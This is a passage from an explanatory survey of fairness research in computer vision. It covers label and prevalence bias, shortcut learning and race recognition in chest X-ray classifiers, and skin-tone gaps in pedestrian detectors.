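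The test labels make the third problem hard to detect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. Suppose that radiologists examined 800 sick and 200 healthy patients and overlooked the disease in 80 of the sick ones. Then 720 patients would be labelled sick and 280 "no finding". A model that reproduced these labels exactly would have a measured error rate of zero, although it would declare 10% of the sick patients healthy. A model that judged every patient correctly would score worse, because it would disagree with 80 of the 280 "no finding" labels and appear to overdiagnose 29% of the patients labelled healthy.

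In this example, however, the correct model appears to overdiagnose the group, whereas the 2021 study measured too much underdiagnosis. Disease that doctors overlooked would hide the study's gap, but labels that record disease in healthy patients could create one. Suppose the software wrongly records a disease in 20% of healthy patients in every group, perhaps because it misreads sentences such as "no sign of pneumonia". If 90 of 1,000 patients in one group are healthy, 18 of them receive a disease label. A model that correctly classifies these 18 as healthy will appear to have underdiagnosed 18 of 928 "sick" patients, or 1.9%. If 210 of 1,000 in another group are healthy, the figure is 42 of 832, or 5.0%. A perfect model would therefore seem to underdiagnose the healthier group more.

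Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) criticised the study in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. A confounding factor is a third characteristic that differs between the groups and also affects the result. Age and sex are likely confounding factors in these collections. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) report in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR, women account for 60% of the X-rays of Black patients and 43% of those of white patients. Young people and women had higher underdiagnosis rates, so differences in age and sex may explain part of the racial gap.

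The original authors answered both letters in a single reply in 2022. They had already addressed some of these issues in their 2021 paper, where they warned that the labels were not an unbiased standard, that nobody had tested how well the labelling software worked for different groups, and that the software could be a large source of bias. They also left patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, out of the insurance comparison because age confounded the results. On prevalence, they took the ethical position that sick people should have the same chance of being recognised in every group, even if one group has fewer of them.

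### How prevalence can produce the same pattern

Bernhardt and colleagues report that the prevalence of the "no finding" label in CheXpert varies with age and race. Among women over 40, 7% of white patients' X-rays had this label, compared with 9% for both Asian and Black patients. Among women under 40, the shares were 15% for white patients, 14% for Asian patients and 21% for Black patients.

Differences like these don't change the error rates if the model's score doesn't depend on the group, because neither formula includes prevalence. But a model that can estimate a patient's age or sex from an X-ray can also learn how often such patients are healthy, and adjust its score. The following example shows how large the effect could be. The shares of 9% and 21% for Black women over and under 40 come from CheXpert, and everything else is hypothetical.

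Suppose the model gives every patient the correct probability of being healthy, based on the image and the group. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)}{P(\text{sick}\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \lambda(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of healthy patients in the group, and the log-likelihood ratio $\lambda(x)$ measures how strongly the image $x$ itself points to health. The first term is the group's starting value. It is −2.31 for the women over 40 and −1.32 for those under 40, a difference of 0.99. Let $\lambda$ follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of +2 for healthy patients and −2 for sick ones, in both groups. The images are then equally informative about both.

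The model classifies a patient as healthy if the predicted probability of that label is at least 0.2, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.39. To reach this threshold, the image must contribute at least +0.93 to the log-odds for a woman over 40, but only −0.06 for a woman under 40.

| | Women over 40 | Women under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients in the group | 9% | 21% |
| Evidence needed to be declared healthy | +0.93 | −0.06 |
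| Sick patients declared healthy | 7% | 17% |
| Healthy patients declared sick | 30% | 15% |
| Sick patients among those declared healthy | 51% | 42% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The younger group has more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis, an inverse pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. As in their study, a "no finding" result is also more reliable for the younger women. Yet this example has no wrong labels, the scores are calibrated, and the model ranks patients equally well in both groups. If the model had ignored age and used the starting value of −2.31 for everybody, the error rates would have been 7% and 30% in both groups.

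A similar combination appears in real data. Zhang and colleagues trained new "no finding" models on MIMIC-CXR. At the same threshold, Black patients had more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis than white patients, but neither the AUC nor the calibration error differed significantly between them. Which age group is worse off depends on the measure. The AUC was much lower for older patients, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found the most underdiagnosis among the young.

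None of this proves that prevalence caused the racial gap. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Glocker and colleagues used, 29% of white patients' X-rays and 38% of Black patients' were labelled "no finding". This difference shifts the starting value by 0.41, less than half the shift in the illustration. The labelling software assigned these labels, so both percentages may be wrong.

Glocker and colleagues tested the alternative explanations using 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR. They resampled the test images to correct for differences in age, disease prevalence and the number of patients in each racial group. The gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear. At a fixed threshold, changing the ratio of sick to healthy patients can't alter the error rate among the sick, so matching the groups by age probably explains much of the reduction.

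The rest of the gap could come from biased labels or from the model having learned different starting values for different groups, because rebalancing the test set corrects neither. In the illustration, the rates of 7% and 17% would stay the same however many healthy women researchers added.

A sick woman under 40 faces the same risk of being missed whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. In the illustration, raising the threshold for the younger group from 0.20 to about 0.40 would bring its error rates back to 7% and 30%, but more healthy young women would be declared sick. The threshold also matters for rare diseases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, concludes that researchers need to report the rule that turns scores into decisions along with the error rates. Taking thresholds into account reduced the misses in some groups,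 but the miss rates remained high.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) developed the objection into a general scheme. It sorts differences between groups into three kinds: how common a disease is, how it looks on the image, and how people or programs label it. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Disparity | Example | Possible correction |
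|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Some racial groups have less access to dermatology clinics, which distorts how common a disease appears to be among them | Resampling or reweighting the data, or adjusting thresholds |
| Presentation | Doctors in one area refer patients for ultrasound at a different stage of the disease | Collecting better data; no general method is known |
| Annotation | Software labels reports in one language less accurately than in another | Labelling the images again with one consistent policy |

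Reweighting works for prevalence disparities because the relation between image and disease is the same in every group, so only the proportions of the data need correcting. It does not fix an annotation disparity, where some of the labels are wrong. If radiologists overlooked a disease in a quarter of one group's patients, counting that group's images twice would also count the wrong labels twice. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one. Jones and colleagues allow that a mathematical correction may work if researchers know how the errors arose, but they doubt that anyone could justify assumptions about this in practice.

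In the population shift that Bernhardt and colleagues describe, a group can be small or unusually young while its diseases look the same as anyone else's. In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different because of body build, equipment or the stage at which doctors take the image, and the model needs examples that show those differences. The disease may also be harder to recognise in one group than in another, and equal error rates are then a poor test of whether the model is biased.

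Some disparities do not need correcting. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and a model that interprets brain scans should take this into account. Jones and colleagues suggest that a model may use a difference between groups only if that difference would still exist when the model was used in a setting without bias. By this reasoning, some of the age gap on chest X-rays could be acceptable, because young people are healthier on average. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues would disagree, since they want equal underdiagnosis rates regardless of prevalence. The dispute is partly about ethics, and better data alone would not resolve it.

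Different causes can produce the same data. The 21% of "no finding" labels among Black women under 40 could mean that these women are healthier, that doctors order X-rays for them for less serious reasons, or that radiologists miss more of their diseases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need information from outside the collection, such as the reasons doctors ordered the X-rays or a second reading by other radiologists.

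Jones and Glocker avoided this problem by creating the bias themselves. For each of eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient characteristic, such as CheXpert and sex, they relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy in the training data. They then trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them with unchanged labels. The effect depended on how easily a model could recognise the group from the image. When a separate classifier identified the group with an AUC below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. When the group was easier to recognise, as with age, race and sex on chest X-rays, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy, and the other group was mostly unaffected.

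Their explanation starts from an equation that splits a prediction into one part for each group $a$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

where $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the patient belongs to group $a$, judging by the image. Suppose that an image shows a 60% probability of disease. In the group where a quarter of the sick patients have false labels, the model would learn a probability of 0.75 × 60% = 45%. If the image gives no clue to the group and both groups are equally large, the model averages 60% and 45% and gets 52.5%, which is still above a threshold of 0.5. If the image reveals the group, the score is 45% and the model declares the patient healthy. The correctly labelled patients no longer compensate for the errors in the other group.

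The experiment shows that false labels can cause real underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models, and that a test with correct labels can reveal it. It doesn't measure how many false labels the public collections contain. It also assigned the false labels to sick patients at random, whereas doctors are more likely to overlook faint signs of disease.

### Vision-language models compared with radiologists

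Newer models can learn directly from radiology reports, without software that first converts them to labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one such model, CheXzero, which learned from the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and the text of their reports. To check for pneumonia, CheXzero compares how well an image matches the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Labelling software can't introduce errors into its training, but radiologists still can, because a report won't mention a disease that the radiologist overlooked.

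The researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from the CheXpert test set and 5,323 from VinDr, a Vietnamese collection. Radiologists had labelled both sets by looking at the images. On the CheXpert images, the model's AUC was 0.92 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the middle of the chest), 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for lung opacity, about as good as the three radiologists' performance or better. But the model had larger gaps in miss rates than they did between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and between Black and white patients. The gaps between Black women and white men were especially large.

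These results answer part of the objection. Radiologists, not software, supplied the test labels. The model and the radiologists also judged the same images, so differences in age or disease severity can't by themselves explain why the model's gaps were larger. But the labels may still favour the radiologists. If radiologists tend to overlook a sign in one group, both the three readers and those who supplied the labels will miss it, and the test will count their shared mistake as correct.

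Prevalence remains a possible explanation. The researchers again used a single threshold for all groups, this time the one that maximised Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). The radiologists made their own trade-off between missing disease and raising false alarms, and the comparison does not separate this trade-off from the ability to recognise disease. The researchers found that prevalence differed significantly between groups in the MIMIC-CXR labels. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features, and it could predict patients' age, sex and, less accurately, race. The conditions for the threshold effect were therefore present, but nobody has shown how much of the gap it caused.

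The small number of patients is another weakness. About 5% of the CheXpert images show Black patients. If the test set had a similar share, about 36 of its 666 images would show Black patients, and roughly half of those would show women. Only images of patients with the disease in question count towards the miss rate. Yet the study reports P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the difference between the model and the radiologists. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the data to estimate uncertainty, and the significance test probably treated these as independent observations. The P values are therefore weak evidence that the same gap would appear in other patients.

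The study used all 357,167 images in MIMIC-CXR for "no finding". Women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 again had higher underdiagnosis rates, and the rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. As in 2021, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. This larger test is much less affected by chance, but its labels come from the same kind of software, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection still applies almost in full.

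The researchers also compared CheXzero with a conventional network trained on extracted labels. The two had nearly the same AUC for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, 0.85 and 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the four other collections. Training without extracted labels therefore did not reliably reduce the gaps, so the labelling software is unlikely to be the only cause of them.

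## Classifiers that read race, sex or hospital from the image

A model can learn a separate rule for a group only if the images contain information about who belongs to it. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex, race and hospital from a chest X-ray alone. The finding about race surprised many radiologists. A disease model can use any of these attributes as a shortcut if it correlates with the disease in the training data. There is good evidence that the images contain this information, but researchers know much less about how often disease models use it and whom this harms.

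### How a shortcut forms

A classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis when the two are correlated. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH's research hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled as present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software used there counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Scoring each image solely by its hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test images.

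The feature also has to be easier to learn than the disease. Pneumonia varies in position, size and density, whereas the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the left or right side of the body tend to look the same throughout a hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The network could do this without the tokens. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

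Training tends to pick up the easy feature and then slow down. With the usual loss function, an image changes the weights in proportion to the difference between its score $s$ and its label $y$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = s - y$$

where $z$ is the log-odds of the score. A network that has learned only to recognise the hospital gives every NIH image a score of about 0.012. This is almost right for the 98.8% of them without pneumonia, so these images have little further effect on the weights, although the network has learned nothing about lungs. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that supports the role of ease. Jabbour's team used image filters to plant false correlations in chest X-rays, and the models became more biased when the planted feature was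 easier to learn.

The shortcut fails when the correlation changes. To test this, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied between sets. In the table, "hospital alone" is the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia using only the patient's hospital, calculated from the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

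| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. With the other four sets, it did significantly worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays show pneumonia, so the figures there are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for the balanced set (0.65 to 0.82) and the most unbalanced one (0.55 to 0.73) overlap. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal results, but weaker evidence that it made the network worse at recognising pneumonia.

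The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH training images had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The 0.931 was misleading because identifying the hospital helps rank patients in the combined set, but not patients who all come from the same hospital. On images from Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815, no worse than within either of the hospitals it was trained on.

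The problem can also occur within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the scanner to guess the diagnosis.

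### Text markers and surgical ink

Developers of early COVID-19 models often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second dataset had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

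The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC still dropped when the researchers trained on the Spanish dataset instead, used simpler networks, or counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

They then edited X-rays to find which features the networks relied on. They swapped the markers that show left or right between one positive and one negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image it fell from 99.995% to 98.8%. Almost none of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection,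 also raised the score.

The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make negative images look positive. It changed markers and image borders, but it also clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does. They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, a patient's sex is recognisable on X-rays from any hospital, so if COVID-19 was more common among men at both hospitals, a model that relied on sex would keep part of its accuracy.

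According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three researchers worked, clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, a dataset from computer scientists, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated.

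Surgical ink allows a cleaner test, because researchers can photograph the same patient with and without it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes such a test of a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with the violet marks surgeons draw on skin. They then cropped the marks out of the images.

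| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false positives. The AUC fell only slightly because the ink raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions alike. The study suggests the scores may have risen because ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. The cropped images gave better results than images that never had ink, so cropping must also have helped in some other way.

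Such a shortcut causes unequal errors when the feature it relies on is more common in one group. If one clinic inked lesions before photographing them and another did not, this classifier would wrongly flag 54% of benign moles at the clinic that used ink and 16% at the other, even if their patients were identical.

### Race on medical images

Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race on a chest X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary neural networks to predict from these X-rays whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white. Their AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the same source as the training images and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks could also tell Black from white patients on chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

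The researchers checked whether the networks were recognising some other difference between the groups. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the disease labels with 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. However, a network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may explain some of the drop, but disease could matter more than the test with labels suggests.

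They also tried to destroy the information by degrading the X-rays.

| Change to the X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | above chance |
| Random noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions the network relied on most covered up | 0.67 or higher |

The researchers added noise and blur only to the test images, so a network that had also trained on blurred X-rays might have done better. In another test, they trained and tested networks on images filtered to leave only fine texture. The networks still recognised race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

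Information about race is also spread across the image. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, so a developer can't stop a model from detecting race by cropping out a corner. Networks trained on a single square reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88 for squares in the upper two rows and 0.60 to 0.75 for those in the bottom row.

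How the networks detect race is still unclear. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how technicians take the images could explain it, since the patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same process at the same locations. However, Lotter (2024) traced part of the race signal in chest X-rays to acquisition settings.

Race is also much harder to recognise in some kinds of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. On the standard four-chamber view, the networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.84 but race with only 0.54 to 0.60. The researchers then varied how strongly race was correlated with age or sex in the training videos. For sex, the mix ranged from equal numbers of men and women among both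 white and non-white patients to only men among the white patients and only women among the others. Depending on the mix of age or sex, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

A network can thus appear to recognise race when it is really recognising sex or age. This can't fully explain the results on chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues found that age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race much less well than the image did. But it is a reason not to treat a high AUC as evidence that race has a biological signature. Race is a social category, and patients of different races may differ in their illnesses, their access to care and the equipment hospitals use for them.

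### From recognition to use and harm

Gichoya and colleagues write that models that can read race from an image "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments don't test that, and they acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities. Information about race in an image may not affect the diagnosis, or may affect it without making it worse.

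Researchers can show that images contain information about a patient's group by training a classifier to predict the group and testing it on new patients. They can also test whether a trained disease model encodes this information by freezing its weights and replacing its last layer with a new one trained to predict the group. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a network that had learned to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR. The new layer recognised Asian patients with an AUC of 0.80, white patients with 0.84 and Black patients with 0.86, although the rest of the network had been trained without race labels. The tables in the final article do not include this result.

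Even so, the test doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on race. The last layer of a disease model computes the log-odds of disease as a weighted sum of features,

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_kh_k + b$$

where the $h$'s are the numbers that the earlier layers produce from the image. A new layer for race has its own weights, and may rely on features whose weight for the disease is close to zero. To show use, researchers have to change the information and see whether the disease score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. That is hard to do with race, which isn't confined to one spot on the X-ray.

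Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, looked for indirect evidence using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's features vary most. In a model trained to detect disease, the first few directions mostly separate sick from healthy patients. If men and women with the same mix of ages and diseases also differ along these directions, the features that matter for the diagnosis also carry information about sex. The researchers resampled the test patients to correct for differences in age, race and disease prevalence. They then made twelve comparisons, testing each of the first three directions for differences between women and men and between each pair of racial groups.

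They applied the method to two models. One was the network from their earlier study *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained on CheXpert in the ordinary way. Four of the twelve comparisons for this network showed a significant difference, all between racial groups. The features most closely tied to disease did not differ significantly between women and men, although a network trained to recognise sex can do so almost perfectly from these X-rays.

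The other was a foundation model that a different team had pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Ten of its twelve comparisons were significant, including all three between women and men. Developers can get this model's features through an online interface but cannot change its weights, so they can only train a new classifier on top. Glocker and colleagues trained three such classifiers on CheXpert, and all three did worse overall than the ordinary network and had larger gaps between groups. Youden's $J$ for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average of all groups, and for fluid around the lungs it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average.

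The model with more demographic information in its features had larger error gaps, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that the information caused them. The foundation model, unlike the ordinary network, could not adapt all its layers to CheXpert, and that limit alone might have lowered its accuracy more for some groups than for others. The test labels also came from the software whose errors may differ by group.

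To show harm, a study has to compare the errors of a model that uses information about race, sex or hospital with those of a similar model that doesn't, using test labels that are correct for every group. Lotter's study comes closer to this than the others because it adjusted for the acquisition settings and found that this narrowed the gap in underdiagnosis, without having to remove race from the images altogether.

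Using information about a group can also help some of its members while harming others. In the earlier illustration with women over and under 40, a model that used age missed more of the sick younger women than one that didn't, but raised fewer false alarms among healthy younger women.

### When a model learns label bias against one group

Whether biased labels harm one group in particular depends on how easily the model can recognise that group. Jones and colleagues call this subgroup separability. They measured it by training classifiers to predict patients' age (under 60, or 60 and over), sex, and either race (white or non-white) or skin type (I–III or IV–VI) from the images in five datasets. The table shows the AUCs.

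| Dataset | Age | Sex | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, photographs of the retina | 0.81 | 0.64 | – |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 0.80 | 0.72 | – |
| Fitzpatrick 17k, skin conditions | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The networks recognised race from an X-ray more reliably than skin type from a photograph. This may be partly because the skin-type labels are unreliable, especially between neighbouring types such as III and IV.

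These are the eleven combinations from the mislabelling experiment described earlier, in which false "healthy" labels harmed groups more when the model could easily recognise them. When the model can't recognise the mislabelled group, the outcome also depends on the group's size. Suppose that patients with a certain kind of image have a 55% probability of disease, but false labels reduce the apparent probability to about 41% in one group. The model flags patients when its estimate is above 50%. If the groups are the same size, the model learns the average, 48%, and misses these patients in both groups. If the mislabelled group makes up a tenth of the training data, the average is about 54%, and the model flags these patients in both groups.

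Even when the groups are easy to tell apart, false labels in one group can reduce accuracy for the correctly labelled group. When the groups were men and women in MIMIC-CXR, the false labels applied to women, but accuracy also fell significantly for men. Jones and colleagues think the model learned separate rules for the two sexes and so had fewer images from which to learn the rule for men.

Jones and colleagues also froze their disease models and trained a new last layer to predict the group, as Banerjee and colleagues had done. Among the models trained with false labels, the features carried significantly more information about the group when the group was more recognisable. They found no significant relationship among the models trained with the original labels, and conclude that these models do not appear to exploit the information. With only eleven combinations, the test could have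 missed a moderate relationship, but the contrast suggests that biased labels lead a model to encode the group.

When a group is hard to recognise, comparing error rates can fail to reveal the bias. In the example with equally large groups, the miss rate rises in both groups, and the error gap stays at zero even if the test labels are correct.

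## Pedestrian detectors: skin tone, age, sex and posture

Researchers have labelled people in street images by skin tone, age, sex and posture to compare how well pedestrian detectors find each group. The clearest result is that detectors miss children much more often than they miss adults. The evidence on skin tone is weaker than press reports suggest, and the best-known figure disappeared when the researchers behind it revised their paper. All these tests used publicly available detectors, so carmakers' own systems may behave differently.

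### Skin tone and the placement of boxes

BDD100K contains 100,000 driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a box around each person but no record of skin tone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, paid online workers to sort cropped pictures of pedestrians into Fitzpatrick types I to III (lighter), types IV to VI (darker), "unknown" and "not a person". Even the same annotator labelled small pictures differently on different occasions, so the researchers kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels (for example, 64 wide by 160 tall), which excluded distant pedestrians. Three workers judged each picture in the training set, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The researchers themselves labelled the smaller validation set, which contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and used it for the main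 test.

Their measure was average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that really contain a person,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Average precision is the mean of the precision measured each time the detector finds another person as the confidence threshold falls. Wilson and colleagues calculated it at an IoU of 0.5 (loose overlap) and 0.75 (strict overlap). For the 40-pixel-wide box in the earlier example, the strict test allows a sideways shift of less than 6 pixels.

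They tested eight models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and one they trained themselves on BDD100K. The table shows average precision in percent.

| Test | Loose, lighter | Loose, darker | Strict, lighter | Strict, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight COCO models, average | 92.0 | 91.4 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Same models, without partly hidden people | 94.9 | 94.8 | 74.6 | 62.1 |
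| BDD100K model | 90.2 | 89.9 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| BDD100K model, day | 91.8 | 91.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| BDD100K model, night | 81.4 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 53.2 |

At loose overlap, the two groups scored almost the same, and two of the eight COCO models did slightly better on darker skin. At strict overlap, the gap was 11.2 points. The detectors therefore responded to darker-skinned people about as well as to lighter-skinned people, but placed the boxes around them less accurately. This greatly lowers the strict score because a badly placed box counts as both a false detection and a missed person.

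The gap was slightly larger when partly hidden people were excluded, so they do not explain it. The way annotators draw boxes might explain some of it. In BDD100K, a person's box often includes an umbrella or suitcase, whereas COCO labels these as separate objects, so a model trained on COCO can outline a person accurately and still fail the strict test. With the same network design, the gap on that test was 9.5 points after training on COCO and 6.3 after training on BDD100K. If the darker-skinned people in these images carried more of these items, that alone would lower their scores on the strict test. Wilson and colleagues did not check whether they did.

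At night the gap reversed, with higher scores for darker skin at both overlaps. The night images include only 69 lighter-skinned and 15 darker-skinned people, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues later cited the paper, incorrectly, for 2.8% lower precision on darker skin in low light. The 2.8-point gap is the BDD100K model's result for all hours combined, averaged over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

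Even the main result is based on few people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by up to 17 points, and one based on 387 by up to 8. They estimated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians, and they knew of no academic driving dataset with that many who appear large in the image. Their formula is cautious because it assumes the worst case. If average precision behaved like an ordinary percentage of people, the 95% confidence interval for the 11.2-point gap would run from about 0 to 22 points. All eight COCO models had a gap in the same direction, but they were all tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement does not show that the gap would appear with other people. The researchers write that the gap also appeared in the larger training set, although unexpected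 results there had first prompted them to look into partly hidden people.

The labelled training images contained about 3.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person, so lighter-skinned people had more weight in the average loss. To test whether that caused the gap, Wilson and colleagues retrained the BDD100K model with the loss for darker-skinned people multiplied by 2, 3, 5 or 10. The table shows average precision at a strict overlap threshold.

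| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter | Darker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Giving darker-skinned pedestrians a weight of 3 in the training loss almost offsets their smaller number. This raised the score for darker skin by 4.8 points and the score for lighter skin by 3.6, so most of the gap remained. The 1.2-point change in the gap is smaller than the random variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points for darker skin. Low weight in the loss is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The gain for lighter-skinned people is surprising because the extra weight did not apply to them. Possibly it occurred because the extra weight fell on large, nearby figures, the only kind used in the test, and a model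 that learns to place boxes better on some nearby people may do so for all of them.

### A skin-tone gap that disappeared on revision

The most widely reported figure comes from a larger test, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), which ran four general object detectors and four specialised pedestrian detectors on street images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons (separate day and night sets) and BDD100K. For skin tone, the researchers used the labels that Wilson and colleagues' online workers had given to 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in the BDD100K training images. They measured miss rates, counting a person as detected even if the detector's box only loosely overlapped the labelled one.

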